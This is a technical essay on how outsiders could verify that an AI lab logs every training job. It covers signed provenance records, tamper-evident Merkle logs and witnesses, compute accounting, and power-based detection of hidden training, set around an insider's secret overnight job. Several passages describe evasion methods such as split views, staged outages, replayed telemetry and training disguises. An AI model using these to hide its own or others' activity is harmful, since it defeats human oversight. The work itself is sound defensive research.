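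Much of this work builds on *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), a framework for ordinary software. The project owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each. Each performer then signs a record with hashes of the step's input and output files. The recipient checks the signatures and confirms that each step started from the files that the previous one produced. This check took less than 0.6 seconds in the researchers' tests on a laptop. The researchers also examined 30 real attacks on software supply chains and judged that three existing deployments would have stopped between 83% and 100% of them. The weakest deployment would have missed five attacks, all involving known or suspected theft of signing keys, because it did not require several people to sign the same step.

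Those results concern attackers who start outside the project or take over part of it. Torres-Arias and colleagues treat someone who performs a step dishonestly the same as a stolen key. Anyone who controls the owner's key can rewrite the plan and subvert the whole chain. In a lab, the leadership is the owner, and any extra signers would also report to it.

In *AIBoMGen*, developers submit training jobs through a restricted interface, and the platform runs them in an isolated container. The platform, rather than the developer, then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a bill of materials with its own key. Producing that record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on a computer with one consumer graphics card, and for a large model the hashing alone would take longer. At one gigabyte per second, hashing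 a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 17 minutes, although many machines could share the work.

The platform's guarantees hold only if users cannot run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. It accepts only approved workflows for simple classification and regression tasks, so a lab whose researchers constantly write new training code could not use it as it stands. Poisoned data in a valid format would pass its checks. Each record covers a single training job, and the developers leave linking records into a full lineage to future work.

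*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that does link the steps. It trains models inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A key generated there signs each record, which includes the hash of the record before it. The system added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests on small models. At the time, support for verifying AI chips was incomplete, and older job schedulers often lacked the monitoring features the system needs. Aguirre and Millet's AICert instead uses a security chip found in most servers to tie the inputs of a fine-tuning job to the resulting weights. It required rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it when they wrote in July 2024.

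Hardware keys make it harder for an administrator to forge a record, but the executive could still get around them. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their analysis, and a lab that owns its data center has physical access to every machine. The executive could also run the overnight job on a machine without the special hardware, and the signatures on other jobs would not reveal it. An ordinary key on a machine that the lab administers offers less protection, because the administrator could change the software that assembles the record, and the false version would still get a valid signature.

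The log therefore needs a signature from someone the lab's leaders cannot instruct. A cloud company that ran the scheduler could sign what it observed directly. An auditor or regulator who only received the entries could sign a receipt for each one, with its hash and time of arrival. If the executive later replaced an entry, the new version would not match the receipt, though the receipt would not show that the original entry was true.

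## How the outside copy is made hard to alter

A receipt is useful only while someone willing to produce it still has it. A custodian's employee who was bribed to delete the overnight job's entry could also delete the custodian's copy of the receipt, and the executive would be unlikely to produce the lab's copy. Cryptographers deal with this by linking all the entries, so that nobody can remove one without changing a short summary that other people already hold.

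### Hash chains

The simplest way to tie entries together is a hash chain. For each new entry, the software computes a link:

new link = H(previous link, new entry)

As in the lineage records, H is the hash function, and changing one entry changes every later link. Unlike those records, which follow one model's ancestry, a chain over the whole log follows the order in which entries arrive, so it also connects unrelated jobs.

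Haber and Stornetta devised this method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to prove when a document existed, even if the company issuing the time stamps was dishonest. Each certificate contained data from the one before, so to backdate a document, the company would have had to change certificates that other clients already held.

Haber and Stornetta also saw that a cheater could forge a whole chain. Hashing is fast, so the bribed employee could drop an entry and recompute every later link in seconds, leaving a chain with no internal flaw. Only someone who had kept an old link could detect the change. Surety, a company that has used these ideas since 1995, has published its current hash in the New York Times (Decentralized Thoughts, *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, 2020). Anyone with an old issue can check Surety's chain against the hash printed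 in it.

Long chains are slow to check because an auditor has to work through every link between an entry and a link the auditor trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving a random entry belonged to a chained log of 80 million entries might take 800 megabytes of data. Their own design needed 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

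### A tree over eight entries

Their design uses a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash, the root, summarises the whole log. For eight entries the tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R8 = H(Q1, Q2) |
| Groups of four | Q1 = H(P1, P2), Q2 = H(P3, P4) |
| Pairs | P1 = H(L1, L2), P2 = H(L3, L4), P3 = H(L5, L6), P4 = H(L7, L8) |
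| Leaves | L1 to L8, the hashes of entries 1 to 8 |

Suppose entry 6 is the executive's overnight job, and an investigator has the entry and a trusted copy of R8. To prove that the log includes the entry, the custodian sends three hashes: L5, P4 and Q1. The investigator then does the following:

1. Hash entry 6 to get L6.
2. Combine L5 and L6 to get P3.
3. Combine P3 and P4 to get Q2.
4. Combine Q1 and Q2, and compare the result with R8.

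If they match, the entry is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and the investigator can check it without the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that today's log only adds to yesterday's. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, with root R6 = H(Q1, P3), and has eight today. The custodian sends Q1, P3 and P4. The investigator checks that H(Q1, P3) equals yesterday's root and that H(Q1, H(P3, P4)) equals today's. If someone had altered entry 6 overnight, P3 would have changed, and no one could feasibly find three hashes that gave both roots.

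These proofs stay small as the log grows. A log of 2^20 entries, about a million, has 20 levels above the leaves, so an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs that uses essentially the same tree, gives a limit for consistency proofs that works out to 21 hashes for a log of that size. Doubling the log adds one hash. The specification also puts one byte in front of leaves and a different byte in front of higher nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

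Speed is unlikely to be a problem either. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, the log entries from a lab that ran 10,000 jobs a day, with three entries for each, would take about 17 seconds a day to process.

### Certificate Transparency

Laurie and colleagues wrote the specification for Certificate Transparency, the best-known working system of public append-only logs. The system records website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless, hacked or dishonest authority can issue one to an impostor. McPherrin (2025) explains in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that before the system began in 2013, a false certificate aimed at a few people might never have become widely known.

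A certificate authority now submits each certificate to public logs, which return signed promises to include it. Browsers check for these promises. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires logging for certificates issued after April 2018. Desktop Firefox began requiring it in February 2025, according to Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, reports that the system has led to several untrustworthy authorities losing their trusted status.

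A job log would lack two of the certificate system's advantages. Browsers enforce the rules for logging certificates, but there is no equivalent check to block a model whose training jobs are missing from the log, unless someone builds a release gate of the kind Tan and colleagues propose. Website owners also know which certificates they requested, while a confidential job log would have few readers, most of them unfamiliar with the lab's work. Even browser enforcement had limits. DigiCert, a certificate authority, says that logging was mandatory only for certificates intended for browsers until Chrome's policy set a deadline of 15 June 2026 for logging all of them.

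The public logs also show that even a one-bit error can do lasting damage. In June 2021 a single bit flipped in the hash of one entry in a log called Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. Ayer's monitoring software computed a root from the first 65,569,149 entries that did not match the log's signed root, and Ayer traced the mismatch to that bit. The operator could not repair the log because a corrected root would have contradicted the one already published, and the log stopped accepting entries.

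The custodian of a job log would also be unable to amend entries. If the executive called an entry a mistake, the custodian would have to append a correction and leave the original in place. The custodian should also run a second log in case the first one breaks. McPherrin cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for a certificate log that runs on one server, so a second log need not be expensive.

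### When one log shows two histories

The bribed employee could build two trees, one with the overnight job and one without, then show the full tree to the lab's safety staff and the other to a visiting regulator. Both trees grow only by addition and pass every proof. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification does not prevent it. Readers have to trust the log's operator or check with each other that they were shown the same tree.

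If two readers compare roots for the same number of entries and the roots differ, the custodian's signatures on them prove misconduct. But readers may never compare roots, so log designers have introduced witnesses, outside parties who sign roots. According to the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness has to remember only the latest root it signed for each log. When the custodian presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and refuses to sign if the proof fails. A reader then accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that this prevents split views as long as enough of the witnesses are honest.

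The number of witness signatures a reader should require depends on the overlap between groups of signers. If a reader requires signatures from k of n witnesses, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories, so a split view succeeds only if every witness in the overlap is dishonest. With two signatures out of three, the overlap may be a single witness. With four out of five, it is at least three, but the log stalls if two witnesses are offline.

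Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a small public service that requires signatures from two of three witnesses. One of the witnesses belongs to Geomys, which also runs the service. That is fine for a demonstration, but a dishonest Geomys could show each of the other two witnesses a different history and sign both itself. A job log should therefore exclude witnesses run by the lab or the custodian, or require more signatures.

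A witness sees the root and the size of the log but need not see any entries, so a lab could accept many witnesses without showing them its work. For the same reason, witnesses cannot judge whether an entry is true, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. The article reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices. Elsewhere, Transparency.dev lists Google's witnesses for development and staging and says the production version is still in preparation. The method works, but a lab that wanted dependable witnesses might have to recruit its own.

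A certificate log run by the company Venafi once signed conflicting histories, apparently by accident. In February 2017, an Amazon storage outage interrupted the log's backups. When the log restarted, it loaded an old backup and signed a root that was inconsistent with its earlier records. Nine monitors received that root in the about two minutes before Venafi stopped the log. Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that the log could not supply a valid consistency proof between this root and the next.

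In the discussion that followed, Ben Laurie argued against disqualifying the log if Venafi could show that no certificate had been lost. Ayer replied that a signed root cannot be withdrawn, and that an exception would make it impossible to check the log automatically. Ayer's rule is safer for a job log, because a custodian who had deleted an entry for the executive could also blame an outage.

### Keys that the machine erases

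Trees and witnesses protect entries only once they have reached the custodian, so entries still waiting on the lab's own machine need a different defence. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) considered a computer that keeps a log and is normally trustworthy, but may one day fall under an attacker's control. One of their examples is a computer run by someone only marginally trusted, who may want to rewrite the log.

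The machine starts with a secret key and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption, it then handles each entry as follows:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which gives a new link.
2. It computes a tag from the link and the current key. Nobody without that key can produce the tag.
3. It hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds the current key cannot recover earlier ones. This property is called forward security. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first one, so it will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate.

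The executive's order comes too late if the administrator first hears of the job in the morning, because the key that protected its entry is gone. If the administrator hears the evening before, the scheme fails, because the administrator can copy the key before the machine erases it or have the machine write a false entry. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) preserves a message in which Kelsey repeats that these logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

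A custodian who shares the first key with the lab could also produce a valid tag for an entry that the lab never wrote, so an executive confronted with the log could accuse the custodian of inventing it. Digital signatures solve this problem because the custodian can check the lab's signature without being able to produce it. In the same message, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version of the scheme that uses signatures.

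Schneier and Kelsey note that none of this is necessary if a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine is always open, because the logging machine can send each entry as it is made. In the proposal examined here, erasing keys is therefore a backup for when the connection is down.

### From the scheduler to the custodian

No lab is known to run a feed of this kind. What follows is a design reasoned from the parts above, applied to the overnight job:

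1. **Creation.** At 23:41 the scheduler accepts job 481207. A logging program on the cluster writes an entry, gives it the next sequence number, 50,212, and includes the hash of entry 50,211.
2. **Signing.** The program signs the entry, moves on to its next key and erases the old one.
3. **Buffering.** It saves the signed entry to disk, so that a crash or a broken connection does not lose it.
4. **Sending.** It sends the entry to the custodian over an encrypted connection.
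5. **Acknowledgement.** The custodian checks the signature, the sequence number and the hash of the previous entry. It adds the entry to its tree, stores the new root, collects the witnesses' signatures and returns a signed receipt with the time of arrival.
6. **Release.** Once the receipt arrives, the scheduler may start the job. The entries for its start at 23:52 and its end at 05:17 follow the same route.

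The custodian should not send the receipt until it has stored the new root. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal. Six of the fatal failures involved logs that had promised to include a certificate and never did. Ayer recommends that a log make no promise until it has signed and stored a root that covers the entry. McPherrin describes a newer design that includes each certificate before acknowledging it. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, planned to shut its older logs in February 2026 in favour of this design (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Waiting for witnesses need not take long, since it added less than a second in Valsorda's service.

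Holding the job until the receipt arrives also limits when it could have started. Haber and Stornetta observed that a time stamp normally proves only that a document existed by a certain moment. To rule out an earlier date too, the stamping has to be part of the event. They imagined a telephone switch that needs data from the last call before it can connect the next. A job that cannot start without a receipt must have started after the time on the receipt and before the custodian received the entry for the job's start. METR had no such limits when it tried to date the OpenAI agents' actions.

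### Turning silence into a visible gap

When no entries arrive, the custodian cannot tell whether the cluster is idle or someone has cut the feed. The logging program should therefore send a signed "still running" message, or heartbeat, every minute. Each one should contain the time and the latest sequence number. The custodian could then read the feed like this:

| What arrives | What the custodian can infer |
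|---|---|
| Entry 50,211, then entry 50,213 | Someone or something removed an entry after the program had numbered it |
| A heartbeat giving 50,214 as the latest number, when the last entry received was 50,211 | Three entries are delayed or missing |
| No entries and no heartbeats | The machine, the program or the connection has stopped |
| Heartbeats but no new entries | No jobs ran, or the program did not record them |

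Without a number in the heartbeat, an administrator could cut the last few entries off the end of the feed and leave no gap. Including the time prevents someone from recording an old heartbeat and replaying it all night. Valsorda's service had a similar flaw at first, because it could have hidden recent entries from readers by serving them an old root. Checking the time on the witnesses' signatures fixed this. When nothing new arrives, that service publishes a fresh root only once a day. That would be too slow here, because the overnight job took less than six hours.

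The feed also needs a recorded beginning and end. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine registers each log with the trusted machine when it opens the log, and writes a final entry before closing it. If the lab's logging program did the same, an administrator could not hide a whole stream by claiming it had never started, or cut one short and pretend it had closed normally.

Heartbeats and sequence numbers depend on the program that produces them, so they don't reveal events that the program is set to skip. The Kubernetes settings let an administrator exempt one engineer from logging, and doing so leaves the sequence unbroken and the heartbeat steady.

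### Outages and delay

The connection to the custodian can fail without any tampering, so the lab has to decide in advance whether jobs can start during an outage. Under the strictest rule, no new job starts without a receipt from the custodian. Jobs already running would continue, so an outage would not stop a large pre-training run, though the run could not restart after a hardware failure. Researchers would find this rule hard to accept if the custodian were often offline. A compromise would be to let new jobs start during, say, the first 15 minutes of an outage while entries wait in the buffer, and then hold any others until the custodian confirms that it has received the backlog.

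The buffer should not run out of space. If each job produced three entries of 2 kilobytes each, 10,000 jobs a day would fill 60 megabytes a day. One ordinary disk could hold years of entries, so the program would never have to drop any, whereas Kubernetes can drop entries when its buffer fills.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest basing the interval between transmissions on how often attacks are likely. If attackers might take over the machine every minute, it should send its entries at least once or twice a minute. An executive can give an order at any time, which favours sending each entry before the job starts. Even a 30-second delay would stop an executive who doesn't think of altering the log until the next morning. If the lab sent its entries once a day at noon, the administrator would have hours to alter them.

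A plotter could also hide a job by causing an outage. The administrator might disconnect the logging program at 23:40, run the job, reconnect at 05:30 and blame the network. The custodian would have no record of the job but could ask about the gap of almost six hours. Such a gap is more suspicious if outages are rare. A feed that is down 1% of the time sends nothing for about 88 hours a year, which is enough time to run 16 such jobs. The custodian should therefore log every outage and ask the lab to explain it, because frequent unexplained outages would make a hidden job hard to notice.

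### The exact guarantee

Suppose a witness signed the root for the first 50,212 entries, and an investigator later asks the custodian for those entries. The investigator hashes them and compares the result with the root the witness signed. If they match, these are the entries the custodian had when the witness signed, unchanged and in the same order. If they differ, someone has altered, added, removed or reordered entries. The check is reliable as long as nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash and the witness is not helping anyone tamper with the log.

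The guarantee is that people can detect tampering, not that they can prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting an entry, and a root cannot restore deleted entries, so the custodian needs a second full copy somewhere else. Someone also has to check for tampering. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and warn that if a log's operator knows nobody will check an entry, it can alter that entry undetected.

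The guarantee covers an entry only after the custodian receives it. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking that a log behaves correctly from checking that its entries are sound, and warns that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. If the engineer gives the overnight job the hash of an innocent dataset, the custodian will preserve the false hash, and every proof about it will succeed. If the entry is never sent, that night's root will still be valid.

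## Showing that no job was left out

Nobody can prove from the log alone that it has an entry for every job that ran, because a job that the logging program never recorded leaves no gap in the log. As with METR's transcripts, an auditor needs a second, independent measure, in this case of what the chips did.

For training jobs, the best second measure is physical, because training keeps chips busy and uses a lot of electricity whether or not anyone logs it. An auditor who knows how many chips the lab has and when each one was busy can check whether the log entries account for all of the busy time.

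### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting means comparing the work a lab declares with all the work its chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have a data center use its registry of chip activity, once outsiders had checked it, to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation:

unexplained chip-hours = measured chip-hours − declared chip-hours

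Each log entry adds its number of chips multiplied by its duration to the declared total. But a log of training jobs leaves out the chips that labs use for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), tests and maintenance. The lab would have to declare the chips and times for this work too, or the declared total would always fall short of the lab's actual chip use.

Suppose the lab has 100,000 chips and the account covers 30 days:

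| Quantity | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Most the chips could do (100,000 chips for 720 hours) | 72.0 million |
| Measured as busy | 70.5 million |
| Declared | 68.4 million |
| Unexplained | 2.1 million |

About 3% of the measured total is unexplained. This could have innocent causes, such as undeclared hardware tests, chips reserved for debugging, or meter errors.

A remainder of 2.1 million chip-hours equals about 2,900 chips running all month. The lab could not have hidden a pre-training run that occupied 20,000 chips for the month, because that would have used 14.4 million chip-hours. But a post-training job on 64 chips for 48 hours uses only 3,072 chip-hours, so the remainder could include more than 600 of them, or about 6,000 jobs the size of the executive's overnight run, which used 347.

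Better meters would not solve this. To notice 347 chip-hours in a total of 70.5 million, an auditor would have to measure and declare everything to within five parts in a million. A 1% error in the measured total is 705,000 chip-hours. Checking totals can rule out a large hidden run, but a small one is enough to train a secret loyalty into a model.

Errors can also cancel out in totals. If the lab hid a job of 347 chip-hours and declared another of the same size that never ran, the remainder would not change.

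Most work on compute accounting is meant to catch larger violations than an omitted job. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. They accept that measurements from outside the chips are imprecise, and recommend them mainly where a small fraction of undeclared compute would not matter much. That fraction does matter when the aim is to show that no job was left out.

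### Declared operations and performed operations

Chip-hours measure time, and two chips that are busy for an hour may do very different amounts of work. A lab could finish a declared job sooner than it claims and use the same chips for a hidden job until the declared finishing time. To detect this from totals, an auditor has to count operations, the individual steps of arithmetic, and work out how long they should have taken. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

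chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the job strictly needs. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Suppose a job needs 10^24 operations, on chips that could each do 10^15 a second. It takes about 694,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation and about 556,000 at 50%. If the lab achieved 50% and claimed 40%, it would have 139,000 chip-hours to spare, enough for 45 of the 48-hour post-training jobs.

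Recomputation widens the gap between declared and performed operations. In each training step, the chips run the model forwards on some data, then work backwards to calculate how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often have the chips calculate some of them again. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a step needs about as many operations as three forward passes. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about as many as four.

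An auditor who estimates from electricity use how many operations a lab performed would therefore have to multiply the declared operations by up to 4/3 before comparing them with the estimate. A lab that claimed to recompute everything but stored the results could use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio that a lab may claim. The strictest cap would allow no recomputation, which they say would make training substantially less efficient.

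Strict assumptions also cause trouble for honest labs. If the auditor assumes that every job runs as efficiently as possible, a researcher with slow experimental code will appear to have used chip-hours that nobody can explain. Baker and colleagues propose assuming an efficiency that labs can achieve in practice, and giving technical help to labs that fall short. This might work for a few very large runs, but it would be tedious for thousands of small experiments.

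### How much work electricity use can conceal

Electricity is an attractive measure because a meter on a cable does not depend on the lab's software. But converting electricity into operations is hard, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the range of energy used per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, an older type of data center chip. The operation that used the least energy took 0.786 trillionths of a joule, and the one that used the most took 19.5, about 25 times as much. Even when they fixed the number format, the energy varied by a factor of two.

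They then calculated how much hidden work a chip could do while its total energy use still looked honest. They expressed this as a fraction of everything the chip could do in the declared number format over the same period. Two limits apply, and the smaller one decides:

hidden fraction = the smaller of the energy limit and (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses, and g is how many times faster the hidden work runs in its own number format. More declared work makes extra energy easier to explain but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case in their measurements had declared work using 42% of capacity and hidden work running twice as fast. That gives (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16, so a chip might do 16% more hidden work than if it had spent all its capacity on hidden work in the declared format.

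That figure is an upper bound, and there may be no real schedule that reaches it. But Kimpson and colleagues also built schedules that matched the energy of an honest run while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Additional checks reduced the bound to 0.059. To apply that bound, an auditor would have to rerun the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed, and rule out the low energy use of a cold, idle chip. The auditor would also have to assume that the hidden work resembled one of the two model components the researchers tested. No method for observing the clock speed independently is ready for use, and without one the bound stays at around 1 even if the auditor reruns the work. If 0.059 did hold for all 100,000 chips, about 4.2 million chip-hours' worth of operations could still be hidden, twice the remainder in the example.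 The researchers tested one chip at a time and do not claim that the figure applies to a whole facility.

Power draw is a much better indicator of whether a chip was busy at all. The idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a fully loaded one draws about 370. An auditor can use that difference without knowing how many operations the chip performed.

### Matching each chip to its entry

Small hidden jobs are easier to find by comparing the measurements and the log chip by chip and hour by hour. With a meter on each machine, the auditor can check every busy period against the scheduler's record of which machines each job used. One night's results might look like this, with invented values:

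| Machine | Measured activity | Declared work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Busy from 23:52 to 05:17 | None | Work without an entry |
| 15 | Busy all night | Pre-training all night | Match |
| 16 | Idle all night | Fine-tuning from 00:10 to 04:00 | An entry without work |
| 17 | Busy all night, in a pattern typical of training | Inference all night | Possibly the wrong kind of work |

Machine 14 is one of the eight that ran the overnight job. The job's 347 chip-hours are too few to stand out in the monthly total, but eight machines that were busy for more than five hours without an entry are easy to notice. The auditor should also look for entries without work, as on machine 16, so that an invented job can't offset a hidden one elsewhere.

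An ordinary computer could compare every reading with the log. With eight chips in each machine, the lab has 12,500 machines. One reading a minute from each machine for 30 days comes to 540 million readings, or about 4 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

The match would have to allow for clocks that disagree slightly and for machines that take a few minutes to start work. Allowing five minutes at each end of a 64-chip job would leave about 11 chip-hours uncovered. The engineer would have to split the overnight job into more than 30 pieces to fit it into such gaps.

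Installing the meters would be harder. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters could measure a whole data center, but precise readings for each chip might require changes to the design of the servers. A meter on each machine is a reasonable compromise if jobs use whole machines, but if several jobs share an eight-chip machine, a hidden job on one chip could go unnoticed while the others are busy. The meters would also need seals or cameras to reveal tampering, and inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

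Matching shows that each busy period has a log entry. The executive could still log the job under a false description or run it on the same chips as a declared job. Catching either requires other checks, such as rerunning a sample of jobs.

### A full list of the chips

All of this assumes that the auditor knows about every chip. A list that is 99.9% complete would leave out 100 of the lab's 100,000 chips, and the overnight job needs only 64. Unlisted chips appear in neither the measured total nor the declared one, so the two totals could still match if the job ran on those chips.

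*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. The chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor, while secret data centers may be hard to find and several small ones can train a model together. Inspectors could start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. According to the report, this could be done immediately if inspectors had access. Later, it might be possible to estimate where chips are from how quickly they respond to servers in known places, but this would probably require better protection against tampering.

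Some of the report's other measures would do little about a small job. The report suggests limiting how much data can flow into and out of a group of chips, such as 128 chips with fast connections to one another. The group could then process customer requests but not take part in a large training run. This limit would obstruct a secret pre-training run spread across a data center, but the executive could run the whole overnight job inside one group.

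### Six possible sources of evidence

The auditor's measurements have to come from somewhere outside the lab's control. Baker and colleagues reviewed the options and interviewed 18 experts. They divide completeness into two questions: whether known clusters did undeclared work, and whether the developer has undeclared clusters. They then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer both. Applied to a job log, the layers would work as follows:

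| Layer | How it might reveal a missing job | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a certificate for every job, and protected software stops the lab from skipping or deleting one | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared jobs | Capturing all the traffic would require redesigned hardware |
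| Analog sensors | Meters record electricity use or other physical signals | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report a job that they know is missing | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Employees' answers conflict with the log | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence without the lab's help | Other parties cannot easily check it |

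The layers are meant to back one another up, so that the executive would have to defeat more than one group of people or set of devices. But Baker and colleagues say that people will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Chip security is a particular worry. They report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Design flaws in chips are also hard to fix after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

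The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. They are strongest when a violation needs many people's help, as a large AI project normally would. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254. But the overnight job needs only one engineer and an administrator. Interviews would still be worthwhile if the auditor chose the right people, particularly the staff who run the cluster and might remember being asked to remove an entry. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI takes over engineering work.

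### Recognising training from outside

Measurements can sometimes show not only whether a chip is busy but also what kind of work it is doing. A training step includes a backward pass and a weight update, which inference lacks. During the update, the chip spends more time moving data than calculating, so its power draw drops briefly. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls regularly.

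In 2026, several teams tested whether outsiders could recognise these patterns. They used GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, or simulations of them.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used the counters built into the chips to detect training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). They recorded nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. From this data they built a program to distinguish training from everything else. It was correct 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training.

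The researchers then spent five rounds devising disguises for training and improving the detector in response. They tried 20 families of disguise, including mixing training with other work and changing its timing or memory use. Once the detector was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, but it was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. The hardest to detect came from an attacker who could inspect an earlier version of the detector. The improved detector identified between 43% and 87% of that training without having been trained on the disguise. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread across several GPUs.

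These results hold only if nobody falsifies the counters. A lab that owns its machines controls the software that reads the counters, so the executive's administrator could replay readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need protected hardware to prevent this. If the lab rents machines that a cloud company operates, the company can read the counters itself, so the method is more useful when that company is also the custodian.

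A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a more recent data center GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it.

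The researchers tested four disguises. An improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, but adding a rule that checked for the power drop during the weight update raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. That would be a serious delay for an enormous pre-training run, but the executive could easily accept it, because a job that normally takes five and a half hours would still finish within a day.

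In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered a meter on the power supply of a whole facility, which would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw. Their method searches for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a dominant training run. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second.

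Of the eight simulated disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per step were a serious problem. The most effective version of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but the detection method still caught 87% of runs over a full day. In a separate test of a small model (30 million weights) on a real chip, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

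The simulation also shows how little a facility meter could reveal about a small job. One large workload used 90% of the computing power, while four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. Kimpson and colleagues included these background jobs in their examples of normal activity, so the detector was set up to ignore them. Each fine-tuning job had 1.25% of the facility's peak computing power, while the overnight job would use only 64 of 100,000 chips, or 0.064%.

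### When training is normal

These studies are about detecting forbidden training among permitted inference. A lab trains models legitimately all day, so correctly detecting training on its main clusters would give the auditor no reason for suspicion. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If a facility is allowed to fine-tune models or run smaller training jobs, their method would detect those too, and could not show which job had produced the rhythm.

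The measurements help check a job log only when the auditor compares them with the log's entry for that chip at that time. The methods above could help with chips that the lab has declared as serving customers, testing models or standing idle, since none of those should involve training. In the invented Slurm record, the executive's job is named "eval_cleanup" and belongs to the safety-testing account. Evaluation mostly means running a finished model, so more than five hours of training on those machines would contradict the entry. If the engineer had labelled the job a fine-tuning experiment, the measurements would have matched the log.

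A November study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), comes closest to this use. Kimpson recorded the current that one H200 drew while idling and during two stages of inference, reading prompts and generating text. These were the declared work. Kimpson then built a detector that raised an alarm when later activity looked different. The detector did not try to recognise training in general, and it needed no examples of forbidden work or disguises.

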